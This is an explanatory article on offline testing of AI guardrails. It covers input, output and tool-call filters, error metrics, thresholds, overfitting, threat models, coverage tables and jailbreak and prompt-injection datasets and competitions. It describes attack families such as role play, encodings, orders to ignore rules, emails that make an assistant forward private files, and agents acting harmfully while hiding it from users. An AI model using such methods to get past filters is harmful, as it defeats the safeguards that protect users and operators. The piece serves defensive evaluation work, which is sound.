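# Offline test suites for AI guardrails: red-team prompts, replayed traffic, overfitting and coverage

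## What a guardrail is and how it is tested offline

A guardrail is a filter that inspects an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it labels harmful. It is separate from the model it protects, called the target model. Most target models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, so companies that run chatbots and AI agents usually add one or more guardrails.

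Guardrails mostly face two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's prompt meant to get a model to do what its rules forbid. A prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who tries to redirect an AI system by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page.

Before releasing a guardrail, developers test it offline by running it on stored inputs, without affecting live users, and counting its mistakes. These tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat. But the stored attacks are always ones that somebody already knew about, so a guardrail can score very well on them and still miss a new one.

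### Where a guardrail sits

An input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the target model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Output filtering seems to be harder. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a recent output filter, reports lower scores for responses than for prompts on all three benchmarks that label both. Some answers also look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe attackers who got the target model to answer in coded language that only someone who had seen the prompt would recognise as dangerous. They responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt.

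Agents, which are AI systems that call tools to search the web, run code or send messages, need guardrails in two more places. A prompt-injection detector scans what a tool returns before that text reaches the target model. The detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) can block the text, flag it, or quote it to mark it as data. A tool-call check examines each action before the agent takes it. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the check receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full arguments of the proposed call, but none of the agent's reasoning. If the check crashes or times out, the call does not run. Anthropic uses both kinds of guardrail in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code.

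A filter built for one position may do poorly in another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of harmless cases. It flagged only 54% of prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, and blocked 10% of harmless cases.

### How a guardrail reaches a decision

Many publicly released guardrails are fine-tuned classifiers, which are language models, usually fairly small, that a developer has trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their training sets have grown fast, from about 14,000 samples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026, according to *TRACE* (2026). The classifier's raw output may be a word or a probability, and the tester has to convert it into allowed or blocked. *DARWIN*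 (2026) gives the conversion rules for six current guardrails. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while for Google's ShieldGemma the tester compares the probability of "Yes" as the next word with that of "No".

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge, doing the same work without special training, if its prompt states the policy and asks for a decision. This approach is flexible but expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) notes that a judge as capable as the target model could double the cost of the service.

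A probe costs far less. As the target model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The catch is that a probe needs access to the inside of the target model.

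Developers often combine these methods. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe classifies the cases it scores very high or very low and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model.

### From one request to a table of counts

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, as a guardrail for the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev gave a harmless test prompt asking what suicide is a harmfulness score of 0.59. The first set-up blocked prompts that scored above a threshold of 0.5, so it wrongly blocked this one. In the second set-up, prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.9 went on to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Jev scored the answer instead. The answer to this prompt scored 0.03 and reached the user.

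Here are the counts for all 970 prompts in the first set-up, which had an input filter and no output filter:

| Outcome | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the prompt | 698 | 24 |
| Target model refused | 5 | 3 |
| User got an answer | 17 | 223 |
| Total | 720 | 250 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags. If every harmful prompt counts as an attack, it is 698/720, or 96.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail flags, here 24/250, or 9.6%. Both rates come from the first row, and a tester can measure them without running the target model.

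The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. In the third row, it is 17/720, or 2.4%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some answers to harmful prompts are harmless. One author read 40 answers that the model gave with no filter in place, and six were safe.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. The 2024 version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged every prompt in both sets.

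### Why the filter and the whole system score differently

In a system with filters on both sides, an attack has to get through three stages, so the attack success rate is a product:

The probability that a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer past both filters is the probability that the input filter passes the prompt, times the probability that the target model complies given that the prompt passed, times the probability that the output filter misses the harmful answer given that the model complied.

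A test of the input filter alone measures only the first factor. In the table above, that factor is 22/720 and the second is 17/22, and their product is again 17/720. The difference between 22/720 and 17/720 is small because this target model answered most of the harmful prompts, 527 of 720, when there was no filter.

It can be much larger. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran nine jailbreak methods against Llama 3 8B, a target model with fairly strong refusal training. As an input filter, the original Llama Guard let 70.4% of the attacks pass, yet only 22.7% succeeded. That looks like a decent result until one sees the figure with no guardrail, 23.7%. The filter stopped three attacks in ten and lowered the attack success rate by a single percentage point, presumably because the target model would have refused most of what the filter caught. Prompt Guard let 59.7% pass and brought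 the success rate down to 16.3%. (Some of the nine methods adjust their prompts as they go, so the filters did not all face identical attacks.)

Xin and colleagues measured a 100% detection rate for Prompt Guard on DrAttack, a jailbreak method that splits a request into innocent-looking parts, but Wang and colleagues measured 6%. The most likely cause is a difference in how they converted Prompt Guard's labels into decisions to block or allow. Prompt Guard labels each prompt benign, injection or jailbreak, and a tester who counts "injection" as a block may get a very different rate from one who does not. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the tester's rule for what counts as a block.

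### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Changing the threshold affects both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. By Cognetti and Krishnamachari's counts, raising Jev's threshold to 0.9 reduces false positives from 24 to 1 out of 250, but it also lowers the detection rate from 96.9% to 91.8%. Most of the additional misses are on the harmful half of XSTest, whose prompts closely resemble harmless ones. The higher threshold misses 30 more of those 200 prompts, compared with 7 more of the 520 in AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful requests. A test on AdvBench alone would have shown only a small drop in detection.

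Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. A perfect filter has an area of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

The area is useful for comparing filters before anyone has picked a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a new probe with several language-model judges on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe had the largest area, 0.962, against 0.953 for the judge DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But on the part of the curve with false-positive rates below 10%, where a real service would have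 to operate, the judge did better, scoring 0.893 against the probe's 0.867 on a scale where chance is again 0.5.

A developer has to choose a threshold for flagging, and the choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Alfano and colleagues chose theirs so that the probe would flag at most 5% (or, in a stricter version, 1%) of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They were willing to tolerate some false alarms on harmless questions about security, so they gave these less weight than missed attacks.

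### What goes into a test, and what makes it offline

The stored material comes from four sources. Curated sets, which experts write or select and then label, give a consistent basis for comparing successive versions of a guardrail. Red-team prompts, written by people or programs trying to break the system, show what a determined attacker does. Replayed logs of real traffic show how often the guardrail would interrupt ordinary use. Synthetic attacks, which a language model generates, add more examples and fill gaps where real ones are scarce.

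Kramár and colleagues' suite for Google's Gemini models draws on all of these. Security experts curated short attacks, along with harmless questions that look like attacks. Most of the ordinary prompts came from user traffic with personal details removed. The team also applied known jailbreaks to the attack prompts, generated long conversations that drift towards harm, and had a language model disguise attacks as stories.

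Offline testing can cover the whole system as well as the filter. Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored Jev's scores and one response from the target model for each of their 970 prompts, then used this data to calculate the result at every threshold. This works as long as the interaction ends when the guardrail blocks something. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail gives the agent a reason for each block, and the agent then proposes a different action. Stored recordings don't contain that new action, so the benchmark tests the same guardrail both on stored single actions and during whole live tasks.

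In shadow running, the next step towards real use, the guardrail receives live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness offline on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, then ran their finished system in shadow on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Since almost all traffic is harmless, that figure is a rough ceiling on the false-positive rate. It doesn't measure missed attacks, so for those the team relied on people who spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the running system.

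Live monitoring begins once the guardrail starts blocking traffic, and it can find attacks missing from the stored material. The security company Sangfor put a guardrail into service on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that monitoring found six threats getting past it over the next three months. Three were new styles of jailbreak, and three were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not previously addressed.

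### Overfitting

A guardrail overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the harmful intent they share. Suppose a developer collects 100 jailbreaks from an online forum where users often open with "Let's play a game", and 90 of the jailbreaks do. None of the developer's 100 harmless prompts contain the phrase. A filter that blocks every prompt containing it, and no others, has a detection rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of zero and an area under the ROC curve of 0.95.

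The next 100 jailbreaks contain the same harmful requests but open differently, and the detection rate drops to zero. The filter is also now used on a website for parents, where 30 of every 100 harmless prompts are about party games and include the phrase. The false-positive rate is now 30%, and the area has fallen to 0.35, worse than random guessing. The filter has not changed. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has nothing to do with harm. Setting aside some of the original prompts for testing would not have exposed the shortcut, because most of the forum's jailbreaks in the test portion would have started the same way.

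Real guardrails are far more complicated than this but make similar mistakes. Xin and colleagues found filters blocking a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, and traced many such errors to words like "bomb" in harmless contexts. The opposite error, missing harm in an unfamiliar form, can be severe. Young (2025) tested ten guardrails in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the accuracy of the best one fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones.

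## Turning a threat model into a list of things to test

Testing a guardrail is more reliable when the developer writes down what it has to stop before looking for attacks to match. This description, called a threat model, covers who attacks, what they want, what they can access and how often they can try. A developer who tests only with attacks that are already available will mostly learn how the guardrail handles those attacks.

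### Writing the threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage in a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A guardrail works only at the stage when the system is in use. For testing, it helps to divide capabilities into the channel through which the attacker can send text, the feedback they get, and the number of tries they have.

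Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions, reads emails and documents, and can send messages. Its guardrail faces at least two attackers:

| | Employee who wants forbidden help | Outsider who sends an email |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get an answer that the rules forbid | Make the assistant forward private files |
| Channel | User message | Tool output (the email) or an attached document |
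| Knowledge | Has read about well-known jailbreaks | Knows which assistant the company uses, but not its settings |
| Feedback | Sees every answer and refusal | Sees only whether the files arrive |
| Tries | About 50 a day until someone notices | As many emails as the spam filter lets through |

The goal and channel determine what the stored tests contain. Knowledge, feedback and tries mostly affect how to run them, but can change the results a lot. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from a centre within NIST, describes prompt injections against agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average over five malicious tasks. The average rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. (It would have been almost 100% if every task had offered an independent 57% chance on each try, so some tasks must have stayed hard.)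 A suite that runs each attack once therefore understates the risk from the outsider in the table, who can send another email.

It also helps to write down what the defender can see. In the threat model of *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the defender can read the target model's activations but can't change the model. That suits a probe, but a company that rents its target model from another firm usually can't read the activations.

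### What public taxonomies supply

Nobody has to invent the harms and attack methods from scratch, because several organisations publish lists of them.

The best-known list is probably the top ten security risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The current edition, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it should have. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the other seven. Three concern what the system is built from: compromised suppliers, poisoned data or models, and weaknesses in embeddings, the lists of numbers a system uses to search its stored text. The rest are runaway use of resources, false information, leaks of hidden context, and careless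 handling of the model's output. According to Cyber Security News, the ranking is based roughly 75% on a vote among practitioners and 25% on data from 7,714 incidents.

This list includes risks that a filter can do little about, such as a compromised supplier, and some of its categories are too coarse for a guardrail test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that OWASP's "prompt injection" includes input from legitimate users. Jailbreaks of every style therefore fall under the same heading as instructions hidden in an email. The list also leaves out many of the risks of agents. OWASP covers models that can call tools and keep memories between sessions in a separate list, as Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes.

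MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is much more detailed. It groups techniques (how an attacker does something) under tactics (why they do it). By November 2025 it had 84 techniques under 16 tactics, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it has grown since, particularly on agents, and now has monthly releases. Each technique has a maturity level based on the evidence for it. "Feasible", for example, means it has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A tester short of time can start with the better-established techniques.

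An ATLAS entry is too general to run as a test. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* explains that an attacker may use an agent's tools to reach connected services, retrieve sensitive information or run code. The tester still has to choose the tools and data, and the wording and language of the attack.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, starts from the harm instead. The paper *AILuminate* names twelve hazard categories. Four are kinds of crime: violent, nonviolent, sex-related, and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law. MLCommons has more than 24,000 test prompts per language for these categories, half of them private. The benchmark covers single exchanges and considers only the content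 of the model's answer, so it doesn't test whether an agent sends a file to the wrong person without saying so.

A hazard category gives the subject of an attack but not the method. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) supplies methods to go with the AILuminate hazards. It sorts single-message jailbreaks into four families: rewordings and misspellings that keep the meaning, encodings and formats that conceal the request, overt devices such as role play or orders to ignore the rules, and arrangements that break the request up or surround it with harmless text. The paper states openly that it excludes longer conversations, attacks that use other languages, and instructions that arrive through documents or tools. Stating exclusions this way is good practice for any test suite.

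A developer can therefore take the harms to test from AILuminate, methods from Maple and colleagues, and agent attacks from ATLAS. The developer has to choose languages and conversation lengths based on who uses the product.

### The coverage table

For the office assistant, the combined list might look like this:

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harm area | Violent crime, weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy, data theft through tools | 6 |
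| Framing | Direct request, role play, fiction, claimed authority, order to ignore the rules | 5 |
| Encoding | Plain text, misspelling, character code, structured format | 4 |
| Language | The eight languages that staff use | 8 |
| Channel | User message, document, tool output | 3 |
| Conversation | One message, several turns | 2 |

A cell is one choice from each row. One example is a request for a colleague's private data, put as role play, in misspelt Spanish, in a single user message. The number of cells is

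6 × 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 5,760.

Ten tests per cell would make 57,600, and a ninth language would add 720 more cells.

Of these cells, 3,456 (60%) mix methods by combining an indirect framing with an encoding other than plain text. Maple and colleagues want every prompt to belong to exactly one category, so that different people label it the same way, and they leave out prompts that combine several methods with none clearly dominant. That makes sense for a public benchmark, but attackers are free to combine methods.

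Some cells make little sense. The outsider in the threat model wants files, and has no obvious reason to hide a request for self-harm advice in an email. The developer can remove such cells but should record why, because coverage is

cells with at least one test ÷ cells in the table,

and every removal of an empty cell raises it without anyone writing a test.

### Pairwise testing

Few teams can fill 5,760 cells properly. Software testers have long had the same problem with combinations of settings, and they often use pairwise testing, the simplest kind of combinatorial testing. The suite must include every pair of values from different dimensions, but not every combination of all six dimensions. For example, it needs at least one role-play attack in Hindi, at least one Hindi attack in a document, at least one role-play attack in a document, and so on for all 315 pairs.

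The two largest dimensions set the minimum number of tests. Eight languages and six harm areas make 48 pairs, and each test covers only one of those pairs, so the suite needs at least 48 tests.

In this case 48 is also enough. Number the languages r = 0 to 7 and the harm areas c = 0 to 5, and write one test for each combination of r and c. Then number the values in the other dimensions from 0 and choose them as follows, where "mod 5" means the remainder, from 0 to 4, after dividing by 5, and ⌊r/2⌋ is r/2 rounded down:

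- framing = (r + c) mod 5
- encoding = (r − c) mod 4
- channel = (r − c) mod 3
- conversation = (c + ⌊r/2⌋) mod 2

All 315 pairs then appear at least once.

The suite is smaller because it ignores interactions among three or more values. A filter might catch attacks that combine any two of role play, character coding and Hindi, yet miss one that combines all three. Framing, encoding and language alone make 160 combinations, so 48 tests leave at least 112 of them untested. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 tests.

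Pairwise testing probably suits ordinary software better than guardrails. If two settings together crash a program, they often do so every time, so one test is enough to find the bug. But a filter may catch nine role-play attacks in Hindi and miss the tenth. Attackers also search for rare combinations that ordinary users would hit only by accident.

Still, 48 tests are a sensible starting point. The developer can then add many more where a failure would do the most damage. An average score won't show where that is. CAISI's 57%, for example, was an average over tasks as different as sending an innocuous email and running a malicious script.

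The 48-test suite covers 100% of the pairs but only 0.8% of the cells, so readers can't interpret a coverage figure unless they know which of the two it counts.

### Three kinds of gap

Here are invented test counts for 20 cells, all of them privacy attacks in English in a single user message:

| Framing | Plain text | Misspelling | Character code | Structured format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 120 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
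| Role play | 90 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Fiction | 60 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claimed authority | 25 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Order to ignore the rules | 150 | 20 | 6 | 5 |

Four cells are empty, so coverage is 16/20, or 80%. Empty cells are the easiest gap to fix because anyone can see them and write the missing tests.

A cell full of easy examples is harder to spot because it still counts as full in the coverage figure. The 90 role-play tests in plain text could all be versions of one famous jailbreak that the guardrail was trained on. Maple and colleagues warn that well-publicised styles, including role play, tend to dominate informal collections.

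Attacks in the same cell can differ greatly in how often they succeed. CAISI found that the strongest attack already in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, succeeded 11% of the time against its agent. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI staff then developed new attacks for that particular model, using some of the user tasks and testing on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The old and new attacks could easily share a cell, with the same harm, channel and language, so replacing one with the other would not change coverage.

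To expose this gap, a developer can record, along with the number of attacks in each cell, where they came from, how old they are, how many are really different, and how often they succeed against the target model with no guardrail. An attack that the target model always refuses is poor evidence that the guardrail is needed or that it works.

The remaining gap is an attack type that nobody listed. It doesn't affect the coverage figure because it is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. AgentDojo originally had no tasks in which an injection made the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out a user's data in bulk, or email phishing links to the user's contacts. A suite built from its list could have reached 100% coverage without testing any of these. CAISI added all three, and the agent frequently did what the attacker wanted.

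Even a carefully built list has this problem. Maple and colleagues searched academic databases and practitioners' collections for attacks from 2015 to 2025, and revised their categories until every attack they found fitted exactly one. This organises known attacks thoroughly, but it checks the categories only against attacks that are already public. When a new attack fits no category, their procedure is to describe what is new about it, look for other attacks that use the same trick, and keep a new category only if it explains something the old ones didn't.

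Adding a newly discovered attack type lowers the coverage figure. If a suite has a test in all 5,760 cells and someone adds a sixth framing, the table grows to 6,912 cells and coverage falls from 100% to 83%, even though the guardrail is no weaker and the developer knows more. A team whose managers reward high coverage therefore has a reason not to look for new types. Statistical methods can roughly estimate the share of attack types still unseen, but they can't identify those types.

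### Harm that a single input does not show

Some attacks consist of requests that are harmless one by one. A fraudster might ask for a polite payment reminder, then for the usual layout of a supplier's invoice, then for the name of a company's finance director. Many honest users ask for each of these things too, and a filter that reads one request at a time receives the same text from them as from the fraudster, so it has to make the same decision for both. No threshold or extra training can change that, so the filter has to be given more of the exchange.

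Cisco, which tested 15 models from five companies, also points out that attackers divide tasks across turns, which single-turn benchmarks can't detect. The test item therefore has to be the whole sequence of requests, with its own label, even though each request would count as harmless alone. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,364 Italian dialogues of several turns in which the attacker's intent emerges gradually. Tests like these belong under the "several turns" value in the coverage table. That value does not cover an attacker who spreads the requests over several accounts, which is a separate entry in the threat model and needs a guardrail that can connect the accounts.

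A filter's input format can also make some cells impossible to test. Fomin points out that Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's original Prompt Guard, accept only text, so they have no place for a tool schema, the formal description of an agent's tools and the arguments each one takes. Suppose the office assistant is about to email the payroll file. This is routine if the recipient is the company's accountant and theft if it is a stranger, but the two tool calls differ only in the recipient argument. The tester could paste the call in as text, but the score would then depend partly on how they wrote it out, and the filter would still have no description of what the tool does.

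These tests should count as misses if this filter is the only guardrail at that point in the system, because a real attack would get past it. Marking them "not applicable" would leave those misses out of the score. Listing them separately as well lets the developer see that the assistant needs a tool-call check and that more training data for the text filter would not help.

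## Collecting attacks and harmless prompts

Once the coverage table sets out what a suite should contain, the developer has to collect both attacks and harmless prompts and label each one reliably.

### Public prompt sets

AdvBench, the set of 520 blunt requests that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used, came out in 2023. According to *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), the attacker's task was to find a single string of text that would make a model comply with as many of the requests as possible. The string was meant to get past the model's training, so the requests didn't need to be subtle.

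In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench relies heavily on words and phrases with overtly bad connotations, which real attackers tend to avoid. A filter with a short list of forbidden words could therefore do well on it. Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are also nearly identical to another prompt (a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same), and over 11% are almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% have no close match, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Results on AdvBench's 520 prompts would thus amount to far fewer than 520 independent tests.

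*HarmBench* (2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, some modelled on AdvBench. It splits them into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and forbids developers to tune on the test items or on anything with the same meaning. Nobody can really enforce that rule for a public list, and a developer who trains a guardrail on several public collections may break it unknowingly. HarmBench also includes a classifier that judges whether a model's answer is harmful. It agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), but GPT-4 is now an old model to compare against.

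HarmBench's behaviours are plain harmful requests, which a tester has to combine with an attack method to get jailbreaks. Running the behaviours alone through an input filter only measures how well the filter recognises such requests.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a plan for a fake charity with a question about businesses that have misused donations. According to the paper, some of the harmless items are borderline, and companies might disagree about whether to refuse them.

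*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset whose jailbreak tactics come from real conversations. The researchers took single-message chats from two public logs and kept those that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged. They ran these prompts through a model with light safety training and kept about 16,850 that drew answers Llama Guard judged harmful. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts, and clustering grouped them into about 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models then combined tactics to disguise plain harmful requests, and two filters removed results that had drifted off topic or were no longer risky. The finished dataset has 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts with responses.

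WildJailbreak is much more varied than AdvBench, but it was selected using existing filters, so it lacks attacks where the moderation filter rated both the prompt and the answer harmless. Those attacks would be very useful to have. WildJailbreak was also intended as training data, so developers have probably trained many later guardrails on it.

Adding more public sets may not help much. Golchin and Wetter describe JailbreakBench and several other sets as derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, so a suite that combines them may contain the same request several times. Public sets are still useful for comparison with older results. A guardrail that fails on AdvBench clearly isn't ready, though passing is very weak evidence that it works.

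### Attacks from people

People can invent attacks that no public set contains, but the attacks they invent depend on the target. If a crude attack works on a weak model, they have little reason to look for a better attack.

The best evidence for this comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

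Afterwards the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% against other weak models.

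Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation might be enough, which is that some attacks are stronger than others, so those that beat the toughest model will usually beat the rest. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates, and 44 attacks is a small sample. But the gap between 44% and 1% is probably too large for these problems to explain.

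The competition tested models, not guardrails, but its result matters for guardrail test suites. A strong target model would resist most attacks collected on a weak one, and the overall detection rate can hide how well a guardrail catches the rest. The 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 make up 1.6% of the 2,679, so a guardrail that missed all of them and caught everything else would have a detection rate of 98.4%. A developer should therefore report the rate separately for each model on which people found the attacks.

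Hand-written prompts from experts have the same problem. The data company Scale AI wrote 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks and ran them on six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the weakest model gave harmful answers to 44% of them, and the best two to under 1% each. For a guardrail in front of one of those two, most of the set can show little more than whether the guardrail recognises the subject.

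Strong attacks are hard to get. The public release from the competition contains 95 attacks on the Qwen model, which the organisers chose because none of them worked on any closed model. That is responsible, but it means the public gets only the weaker attacks. The UK and US institutes have the full data, and AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open ones. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, adds that withholding the other attacks from the public keeps the benchmark usable for future tests. Other developers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark, or pay people to attack a strong model.

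Even good attacks go out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each new defence. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants in the original competition kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate until the end, so they had not run out of attacks to find.

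### Generating attacks from a written policy

The best-documented synthetic suite is the one for Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of input and output filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built to stop people getting help with weapons of mass destruction. They generated their data in roughly these steps:

1. People write a policy in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, buying restricted chemicals is on one list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the other.
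2. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes prompts for every category and then writes harmful and harmless answers. The developer knows the intended label of each item in advance.
3. Another model removes refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal with the label "harmful" is an error in the data.
4. Augmentation turns each item into many. Models translate it, paraphrase it, change the surrounding instructions, apply known styles of jailbreak, and combine these changes.
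5. A check removes variants that have lost their meaning. The helpful-only model answers both the variant and the original question, and the variant stays only if the two answers overlap enough.

Sharma and colleagues applied the meaning check to their test prompts, which they built from ten questions about chemical weapons. They also dropped any prompt that did not get a harmful answer from the helpful-only model. To test the filters on unfamiliar attacks, they built a separate set of 5,681 attempts using methods absent from the training data.

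These checks keep out nonsense, but they also tie the suite to one model's abilities. If a disguise was too complicated for the helpful-only model of 2024, the checks removed the attack, though a newer target model might understand it easily. The generator also works from descriptions of known techniques, so it mostly produces new examples of them.

### Synthetic scores and live attacks

The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. No single method got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the filters would also stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the great majority of questions in a subject.

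In a week-long demo in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model behind these filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's report on the demo (2025) says that 339 people took part and that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people passed them all in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their successful methods included ciphers, which were also in the synthetic set, so including a type of attack in the suite had not been enough to stop it.

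The 4.4% is consistent with the universal jailbreak. The percentage is an average over fixed attacks, while the participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and needed only one method that worked.

A strict enough filter can resist attacks for longer. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks on an earlier prototype, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

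For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter reading prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
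| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

This is consistent with the team's earlier results on stored red-team exchanges, where combining a probe with a separate filter gave the lowest attack success rate. The system in the last row uses that combination.

The live counts are too small to be conclusive, though. If the final system had been as easy to break as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

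Synthetic and stored attacks thus seem useful for choosing between designs. They did not predict whether a determined person would get through.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

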